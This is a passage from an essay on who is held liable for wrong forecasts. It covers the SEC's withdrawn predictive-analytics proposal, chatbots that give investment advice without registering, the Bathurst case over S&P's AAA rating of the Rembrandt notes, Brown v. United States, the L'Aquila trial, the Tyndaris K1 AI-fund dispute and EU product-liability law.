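The best objection to the proposal was that it was too broad. It covered any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". In *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest*, Commissioner Mark Uyeda (2023) noted that even the SEC accepted that this included a spreadsheet with financial formulas. He thought it could also include a pocket calculator, so a firm would have to document why its calculators had no conflicts of interest. A rule that treats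 a retirement spreadsheet like a model trained on millions of customers' behaviour will waste a lot of time.

Uyeda also argued that the SEC had dealt with conflicts in 2019, when it tightened the rules for brokers and explained advisers' fiduciary duty. This objection is weaker, because under the existing duty an adviser can often keep a conflict if it discloses it properly, as Ally did from August 2025. The proposal would have required more than disclosure, though whether it should have is debatable. In March 2024 a divided SEC advisory committee recommended narrower definitions and more emphasis on disclosure.

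The SEC withdrew the proposal under new leadership. It issued the notice on June 12, 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on June 17 (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). The notice covered 14 proposals, and the SEC will need a new proposal and a new round of comments if it decides to regulate in these areas (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025).

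Even in its original form, the rule would not have required forecasts to be accurate. It explicitly covered forecasting but addressed only whose interests the forecasts served, so a robo-adviser with useless forecasts and no conflicts of interest would have complied.

Another withdrawn proposal might have done more about the risk that many firms rely on one model. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists an October 2022 proposal on advisers' outsourcing among those withdrawn. It would have required advisers to check and monitor the suppliers of important functions, including investment models, and to name those suppliers in their filings. The SEC would then at least have had a list of the suppliers that many advisers share.

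### Chatbots that answer without registering

Investors can also ask a general chatbot what to buy instead of using a robo-adviser, and the studies of ChatGPT outages suggest that many already do. American law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A chatbot's recommendation to a subscriber to sell a particular share is advice about a security. Its maker can argue that it sells a general tool, that nobody pays it specifically for investment advice, or that it qualifies for the publisher exclusion, which the Supreme Court read broadly in *Lowe v. SEC*.

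The reply is fairly strong for a question such as what a bond is, but it gets weaker as the conversation becomes more personal. Suppose a 60-year-old woman describes her savings, debts and pension to a language model, and it tells her to put half her money into technology shares. If she asked through a robo-adviser's app, the firm owes her a fiduciary duty and has to be able to defend the advice. If she asked the same model on its maker's website, she could get an identical answer, but probably nobody would owe her that duty.

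Registration also limits the terms a firm can put in its contracts. The SEC penalised both Titan and Global Predictions for contracts that gave clients the false impression that they had waived legal rights. Chatbot companies have much more freedom to state in their terms that users shouldn't treat answers as professional advice, and they commonly do.

European regulators have mostly relied on warnings. In March 2025 ESMA cautioned retail investors against relying on public AI tools for investment decisions. Such warnings are sensible and easy to issue, but someone who has just received a fluent, confident answer about their pension may not look for one.

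The SEC continues to monitor the advisers it supervises, and its 2026 examination priorities include checking whether firms describe their AI accurately. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* describes the Ally case as a reminder that delivering advice by algorithm doesn't weaken the fiduciary duty. The examinations and the duty give a company some reason not to become an adviser, since an unregistered chatbot avoids both.

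Even if the SEC decided that a chatbot's maker had to register, it would have trouble gathering evidence. The SEC could penalise Hedgeable for missing paperwork because registered advisers must keep the documents behind any return they advertise. An unregistered chatbot maker has no such duty under the Advisers Act. The user may have deleted the conversation, and asking the model again may produce different advice.

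## Who has been made to pay for a wrong forecast

Someone who loses money on a forecast can sue the forecaster without waiting for a regulator, but few of these claims have succeeded. Courts have made forecasters pay for wrong forecasts only when they found the work behind them careless or dishonest.

### Publishers, opinions and the speech defence

In the United States, a forecaster who publishes the same forecast to everyone starts with strong legal protection. Christopher Lowe kept selling stock-market newsletters after his firm lost its registration as an investment adviser because of his criminal convictions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to register, because the Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine publications and Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalized advice. Three justices agreed with the result but based it on the constitutional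 right to free speech.

The ruling exempted publishers from an adviser's duties but not from fraud law. The SEC later sued Yun Soo Oh Park, who picked shares online under the name Tokyo Joe, accusing him of falsifying his track record and lying about his own trades. Park argued that he gave no personalized advice. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2000, and Park settled the next year for about $750,000. A company that sells a weekly bulletin of forecasts closely resembles Lowe, unlike one whose agent answers a customer's question about their own pension, even if both companies use the same software.

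Credit-rating agencies have also used free speech as a defence. A Colorado school district sued Moody's for publishing a "negative outlook" on the district's finances during a bond sale, saying this had raised its borrowing costs. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because the phrase was too vague to prove false. Numerical forecasts are less vague, but a single outcome can't prove one false either. A vendor that advertises its calibration is more exposed to liability, since a record of outcomes can show that claim to be false.

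The defence is weaker when only a few people see the rating. In 2009 a judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings the agencies had supplied to a select group of investors. The defence also doesn't cover lying. In 2015 Standard & Poor's (S&P) agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and a group of states that it had knowingly inflated its ratings of mortgage securities, though it did not admit breaking the law.

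Vendors of forecasting agents can't yet count on free speech as a defence. In 2025, in an early ruling in a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

### What a careless forecaster's victim has to prove

A claimant who can't show that the forecaster lied will usually allege negligent misrepresentation. They have to prove that the forecaster owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something false, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it.

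Courts limit the duty of care because one careless sentence can reach millions of readers. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". This limit protected rating agencies for decades. The Monash Law E-Briefing (2014) notes earlier rulings that an agency owed no duty to investors it couldn't name, and that the disclaimers printed with a rating removed any liability. Private weather forecasters have also been protected. In 1999 a federal court in Florida dismissed a claim against The Weather Channel over a death at sea, because a broadcaster owed its viewers no duty to forecast accurately.

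Falsehood is also hard to prove, because a forecast is about the future and isn't obviously false on the day someone makes it. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Esso v Mardon* (1976). Esso had told a prospective tenant that a new petrol station would sell 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. But the local council had made Esso turn the station round so that its pumps didn't face the main street, and Esso never revised the forecast. The station sold 78,000 gallons in its first 15 months. The court held that Esso had not guaranteed the figure but had promised that it had prepared the forecast with reasonable care, and that this promise was untrue.

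A forecast implies that somebody competent prepared it, and it is sensible to hold the forecaster liable when that is false. A court can test the implied claim with evidence from the day of the forecast, and the forecaster isn't liable just because the prediction turns out wrong.

### How S&P came to rate the Rembrandt notes AAA

In the fullest example, 13 Australian town councils bought about A$16 million of investments called Rembrandt notes in 2006 and 2007, after S&P had given the notes its top rating, AAA. The councils got back less than 10% of their money in October 2008. The trial judge, Jayne Jagot, explains what went wrong in her summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd* (2012).

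The Dutch bank ABN Amro designed the notes. Buyers in effect sold insurance against default by the companies in two credit indices. They collected premiums and lost money whenever the market price of that insurance, called the credit spread, rose and stayed high. The notes exposed buyers to up to 15 times the sum they had invested. The design required larger bets after losses, up to that limit, a strategy ABN Amro itself compared to a gambler doubling his stake. Over ten years the notes would either earn enough to stop taking risks or lose about 90% of their value and close.

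S&P rated the notes by simulating them, typically 100,000 times. To be rated AAA, the notes had to fail in fewer than 0.728% of the runs. So this AAA, unlike most ratings, stood for a definite probability, which depended on a few inputs that S&P chose and held fixed in every run.

The worst input was volatility, which sets how sharply spreads can move. S&P had used 35% for a similar product, and at that level the notes could not get a AAA rating with ABN Amro's other inputs. ABN Amro then told S&P in writing five times that the average since the indices began was 15%, when it was about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the average but didn't, and it used the bank's figure in its main simulation.

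| Input | S&P's assumption | What the evidence supported | Result of changing that input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of spreads | 15% | about 28% | not AAA, even at 25% |
| Starting spread | 0.36% | 0.294% on the day of the rating | not AAA |
| Years of low spreads (0.40%) | one | no reason to prefer one year to two | not AAA with two |
| Gain from renewing contracts | 7% | defensible, but S&P never tried a worse figure | below investment grade without it |

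The last two results come from the first version of the product, and S&P treated the councils' notes as a copy of that version. S&P also ignored what it would cost investors when companies in the indices were downgraded. In its model, the notes looked safer when the assumed long-run spread was higher, which should have raised concern because high spreads are a sign of trouble. At least one person at S&P thought ABN Amro had effectively "gamed" the model.

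By October 2006 S&P had realised that 15% was too low and decided on 25%. It still rated the councils' notes AAA on October 31, without running a new simulation. The senior analyst on the rating had called S&P's ratings of these products "analytical bs at its worst" in an internal message. Jagot therefore found that S&P had not only been careless but had also represented, by rating the notes AAA, that it had reasonable grounds for its opinion when it knew it did not.

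A general description of S&P's method would not have helped the councils much, because simulating an investment 100,000 times sounds thorough. They needed to know what the inputs were, where each one came from and how changing it affected the result. Forecasting agents can fail in the same way when a customer supplies the background facts, as in FutureSearch's Intel example. A vendor should be especially careful when whoever supplies a figure wants a particular result.

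### Why the court found a duty

Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the finding against the rating agency S&P in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* says the case is believed to be the first in which a court gave judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

S&P no longer defended the rating. It argued that it owed the councils nothing, because it had no contract with them, didn't know who they were and published tens of thousands of opinions that anyone could read. According to *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014), S&P also said the trial ruling would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees".

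The judges replied that the group was limited to buyers of Rembrandt notes, even if S&P couldn't name them. S&P knew the number of notes and the minimum purchase, which capped the number of investors at 80. It also knew what they stood to lose, and the notes had a ten-year term. ABN Amro had hired S&P to get a rating it could show these buyers.

Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports the finding that S&P's rating was the only information the councils had on the notes' creditworthiness, and that no council could have repeated or "second-guessed" the analysis. S&P had a duty to take reasonable care in forming and expressing its opinion about credit risk, but the opinion didn't have to be right.

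Jagot had split the councils' loss equally between S&P, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services, the adviser that sold them the notes. The adviser had also lost nearly A$16 million on about A$26 million of the notes that it kept, and S&P and ABN Amro each had to pay half of that loss. Including a third of an earlier settlement, S&P's total came to about A$14 million before interest and costs, a small fraction of the American settlement. The appeal judges also narrowed the kinds of claim that defendants can split among themselves.

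It's unclear how far the ruling reaches. Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would follow it so readily, because investors who make no attempt to assess the risk could then recover their losses from the agency. They cite an English judge's view that default risk is the one thing sophisticated investors should be expected to judge for themselves. In *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors*, CMS also expects claims to be much harder for sophisticated investors or when the product is simpler.

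Liability for an automated forecast probably depends on who asked for it. FutureSearch's example of the couple buying a house near Melbourne is closer to *Bathurst* than a public leaderboard is, because the forecast vendor knows the customer, the purpose and roughly how much money is at stake. But house buyers can pay for a second opinion, which the councils couldn't practically do. Even so, Britain's highest court held in 1989 that a surveyor who valued a modest home for the lender also owed a duty to the buyer, despite a disclaimer.

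### The European rule for credit ratings

In 2013, the European Union gave investors a right to sue rating agencies. Under Article 35a of its rating-agency regulation, they can claim damages if an agency broke one of the listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affected a rating. Investors must also show that they "reasonably relied" on the rating when they bought, kept or sold the investment, according to the text reproduced by Better Regulation.

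An inaccurate rating isn't a breach. The listed rules cover matters such as conflicts of interest, methods and disclosure. A European investor in the councils' position would need to identify a broken rule and then prove gross negligence, a stricter standard than the carelessness that was enough in Australia. National law defines gross negligence, so its meaning could differ between France and Austria. The agency holds most of the evidence, and critics have complained from the start that the article does little to help investors obtain it. *Civil Liability of Credit Rating Agencies after CRA 3* argues that the article leaves the old difficulties of proof unsolved. Investors seem to have made very little use of it.

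Still, Article 35a's approach would suit forecasting products. It bases liability on specific duties that a forecaster can check in advance, rather than on a judge's decision years later about whether the forecast was good enough.

### A missed storm and a broken buoy

Governments have even more protection than private forecasters. On November 21, 1980, two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service had forecast good weather. By the next morning they were in a storm too strong for them to turn back, and it killed four men. Later forecasts lagged behind the storm, predicting winds of 40 to 50 knots when one boat was already in winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet.

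A weather buoy near the fishing grounds had been sending erratic wind readings since September, so the government had stopped passing them to its forecasters. One possible replacement buoy had drifted away and needed work, and another was lost at sea. The families' expert said good readings would have let the forecasters warn the boats in time. The trial judge agreed and awarded $1.25 million, according to the writer Alfie Kohn.

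In *Honour Brown v. United States of America* (1986), the First Circuit appeals court reversed an award against the government over its forecasts. The trial judge had reasoned that the government encouraged fishermen to rely on its forecasts and so had to make them carefully. The law makes an exception for discretionary decisions, including how much to spend on a service, and Americans can't sue their government over them. The appeals court answered that people rely on every government service, so the trial judge's reasoning would abolish the exception.

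The families' best precedent was a 1955 case in which the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse go dark. The Supreme Court held the government responsible because sailors trusted a light that appeared on official lists. The appeals court said the buoy was different because nobody had told the fishermen it was working. The government had given them a prediction, which draws on many sources. The court reasoned that if the government were liable for wrong forecasts, judges would have to decide how many buoys and computers the country needs. It also worried that agencies facing lawsuits over imperfect services would provide none.

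These arguments are strong for decisions about spending but much weaker for decisions about disclosure. The families said the government should at least have announced that it had stopped using the buoy's wind data. The court replied that the Weather Service had a policy of not reporting how its system worked, and called this "a highly reasonable choice". But an announcement would have cost almost nothing, and a captain who knew about the gap might have stayed closer to shore. The National Hurricane Center now publishes far more about its models and their errors than that policy would have allowed.

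Later courts have followed the decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Aviation Underwriters Inc v. United States* cites a 2001 ruling that protected the Weather Service after it failed to warn of riptides.

### The L'Aquila trial

Italian prosecutors brought criminal charges over public reassurances given before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. Small earthquakes had shaken the town for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents by predicting a large one. On March 31, the government's advisory commission on major risks met in the town. In a television interview that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. The earthquake struck on April 6 and killed more than 300 people.

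The scientific claim was wrong, because a swarm of small earthquakes raises the chance of a large one, although the chance usually stays below 1%. Prosecutors said the reassurance had persuaded some residents to stay indoors that night, when they would normally have slept outside after a strong tremor. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter, sentenced each to six years in prison, and ordered them to pay millions of euros in damages.

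Italian prosecutors charged six scientists and an official, De Bernardinis, with carelessly assessing the risk of an earthquake and falsely reassuring the public, although many news reports said that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict it. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut the sentence of De Bernardinis, who had told the public there was no danger, to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, leaving only his conviction in place.

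The trial did harm long before the appeals ended. The physicist Luciano Maiani, who headed the commission, resigned the day after the first verdict, and colleagues also resigned. A forecaster in another country could easily have concluded that it was safest to say nothing or to warn of everything.

### The AI fund that never got its judgment

A case about an investment fund came close to testing liability for an AI's forecasts in England. Bloomberg's *Can You Sue a Robot When it Loses Your Fortunes?* describes how the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li met Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris in Dubai in March 2017. Costa was selling a fund run by K1, a system that read news and social media to predict the direction of American share prices. He showed Li simulations that showed double-digit returns. Li let K1 trade $2.5 billion, including $250 million of his own money and the rest borrowed.

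On February 14, 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise and placed an order for $1.5 billion of futures. The index fell instead on news of high inflation. The fall triggered a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically after a drop of 1.4%, and the fund lost $20.5 million, about 8% of Li's own money. The index recovered within hours and closed higher. K1's forecast for the day was arguably right, and Li lost the money because of the stop-loss.

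Li's company, VWM, told Tyndaris to stop trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Li said he had been told that K1 would set the stop-loss itself each day, but Costa said he had told Li that people would set it. The founder of the company that built K1 told Bloomberg that the system was never designed to set a stop-loss. The parties also disagreed about how thorough the backtests had been.

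According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), the High Court would have had to consider how much testing Tyndaris had done and how much human intervention was appropriate. But Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025) reports that the case settled in May 2020, so no judge ruled on these questions. Most of the dispute was about what one man had told another, and a dated document describing K1, its tests and its stop-loss rule would probably have resolved much of it.

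Courts seem unlikely to let a company blame its software. Collyer Bristow describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the chatbot's statement was about an existing policy, which made it much easier to prove false than a forecast.

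Proving dishonesty may be harder when no person wrote the statement. Simmons & Simmons explain that in a Singapore case about a trading program, the judge looked at what the programmer knew when writing it. This worked because the program was "largely deterministic". A language model's developer doesn't know in advance what the model will output about a particular share, so a court would probably have to ask what the company knew about the model's errors and when.

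### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Few losses from forecasting products qualify, however, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. They can't claim for pure economic loss, such as money lost on a bad investment.

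| Loss after a wrong forecast | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A saver loses €20,000 in a robo-adviser's portfolio | No, the loss is purely economic |
| A family overpays for a house because of an online estimate | No, the loss is purely economic |
| Frost kills a farm's crop after an app forecast a mild night | No, the farm uses the crop only for business |
| A storm that a navigation app missed injures a holiday sailor | Possibly |
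| A flood ruins furniture that a family would have moved after a warning | Possibly |

Even in the last two cases, the maker could argue that the forecast is information and not a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the rules. The injured sailor would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the forecast. That seems the better argument if the program had a bug, but it is weaker if the program worked as designed and the storm was hard to predict.

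A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped more people who lost money. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and made it easier to prove that an AI provider's fault had caused a harm, including financial harm where national law already allows such claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Europeans who lose money on a careless forecast must rely on national contract and negligence law.

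### What a government buyer can do

A government that buys forecasts can protect itself in the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to refund part of the price if its forecasts don't beat a naive baseline by 10% over 500 questions. Contract law covers purely economic losses, and the buyer doesn't have to prove negligence if the vendor promised a result.

American agencies also have the False Claims Act, which makes a contractor pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if it knowingly makes false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A vendor that won a $10 million contract by advertising 90% accuracy it had never measured could owe more than $30 million if the product was worthless. Employees, who are often the only people who know that the company never measured accuracy, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the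 money, usually 15 to 30%.

The Act can apply to estimates as well as statements of fact. In 1999 a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a contractor's allegedly false cost estimate, since an estimate implies that the person making it knows facts that justify it. The reasoning resembles *Esso v Mardon*. But the Act doesn't punish an honest forecast that turns out wrong, and a false statement must be important enough to have affected the government's decision to pay.

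### Strict liability

Lawmakers could go beyond these cases and make vendors pay for every wrong forecast, even if they were careful. Manufacturers already have this kind of liability for defective products, such as kettles that explode. The argument for extending it is that customers can't see inside a complex model, while vendors can, and that vendors can also spread the cost of mistakes over all their customers.

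The strongest objection is that nobody can say which probability forecasts were wrong. Suppose a vendor charges $5 for a forecast that gives a 10% chance to an event that would cost the customer $1,000. If the vendor has to cover that loss whenever the event happens, a perfectly calibrated vendor would owe $100 per forecast on average. It would have to charge at least $105 and would then be selling insurance. Many customers who wanted a cheap estimate would get none. The vendor could also escape liability by always saying 50%, which would be useless but hard to call wrong.

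Insurance might not work well either. One model's mistake can harm thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers can't spread those losses the way they spread losses from house fires.

### Negligence with a duty to test

A more moderate rule would make vendors liable only for careless forecasts and define what care requires. A vendor might have to test each new version on fresh questions, compare it with a naive baseline, and check important figures supplied by interested parties. S&P would have failed the last requirement. Article 35a is a rough precedent for listing the duties in advance, although liability under it requires at least gross negligence.

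Causation is the hardest problem for this rule. The councils could prove it relatively easily because AAA was a threshold, and they would not have bought the notes without that rating. Most forecasts have no threshold. If a careless vendor said 20% and a careful one would have said 30%, the customer has to show that the difference would have changed their decision. Customers who have just lost money will say it would have, and may sincerely believe it. They could make this easier to prove by writing down beforehand what probability would make them act, but few people do.

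Judges and juries also know how things turned out, so a storm that killed four people looks more predictable to them than it did to the forecaster. An expert can nearly always find a lapse, such as a buoy that somebody should have repaired. A fixed list of tests limits the effect of hindsight, but vendors may then run only those tests.

### A safe harbour for published records

Another proposal would protect forecasters from claims over honest mistakes if they publish complete track records. American company law already has a similar safe harbour. Since 1995, a listed company that forecasts its own earnings has generally been safe from investors' lawsuits if it labels the forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. Congress wanted companies to forecast more and worried that lawsuits were stopping them.

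A track record would be a better condition than a warning, because warnings are easy to copy and contain little information about a particular forecaster. It would also give vendors a reason to publish their records, which most now keep private.

The strongest objection is that a consistently terrible forecaster could gain immunity by disclosing its record. Customers who understand Brier scores would avoid the vendor, leaving the losses to those who don't. An excellent record can also be irrelevant. Even if S&P had published every default on its AAA bonds since the 1970s, the councils would have learned almost nothing about a product that ABN Amro had invented that year. So the protection would have to apply only to the kinds of question the record covers. It should also end when the vendor learns of a serious error and keeps selling, as S&P did in October 2006.

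### Whether liability silences useful warnings

All these rules are open to the objection that forecasters who might have to pay will say less. A forecaster usually receives only a small part of the benefit of a good warning but could be liable for all the harm from a bad one. Suppose a free flood-warning app saves its users £10 million a year, causes £1 million of losses through careless errors and earns £200,000 from advertising. If its owner has to pay for the losses, the owner will shut the app down, and the public will be £9 million a year worse off.

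In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to greater liability for ratings quoted in the official documents for new bonds. The agencies responded by refusing to let anyone quote their ratings in those documents. Because the SEC required ratings in the documents for certain bonds backed by loans, sales of those bonds stopped almost at once, and within days the SEC's staff waived the requirement. The agencies kept rating bonds, but their ratings no longer appeared in the documents, where investors could most easily have sued over them.

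Liability can also distort the warnings people do issue. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that rating agencies issued more false warnings after the same law, which also changed other rules. The L'Aquila prosecution punished reassurance, so it gave later commissions a reason to exaggerate. If courts punished only false alarms, forecasters would have a reason to keep quiet until a disaster was nearly certain.

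The objection is much weaker for paid forecasts. A vendor can include the cost of careful work in its price, as many professions already do. British surveyors still value houses more than three decades after the courts made them answerable to buyers. Contracts can also cap a business customer's claim, for example at ten times the fee, so that one mistake doesn't ruin a small vendor.

Forecasts can improve even when nobody can make the forecaster pay for errors. American weather forecasters have had almost complete protection from liability since *Brown*, and their hurricane track errors have fallen greatly. They had public money and published scores, and they didn't sell their forecasts. A start-up that has raised money on its accuracy claims is in a very different position, and it may not check a number that could undermine those claims unless somebody can make it pay for failing to.
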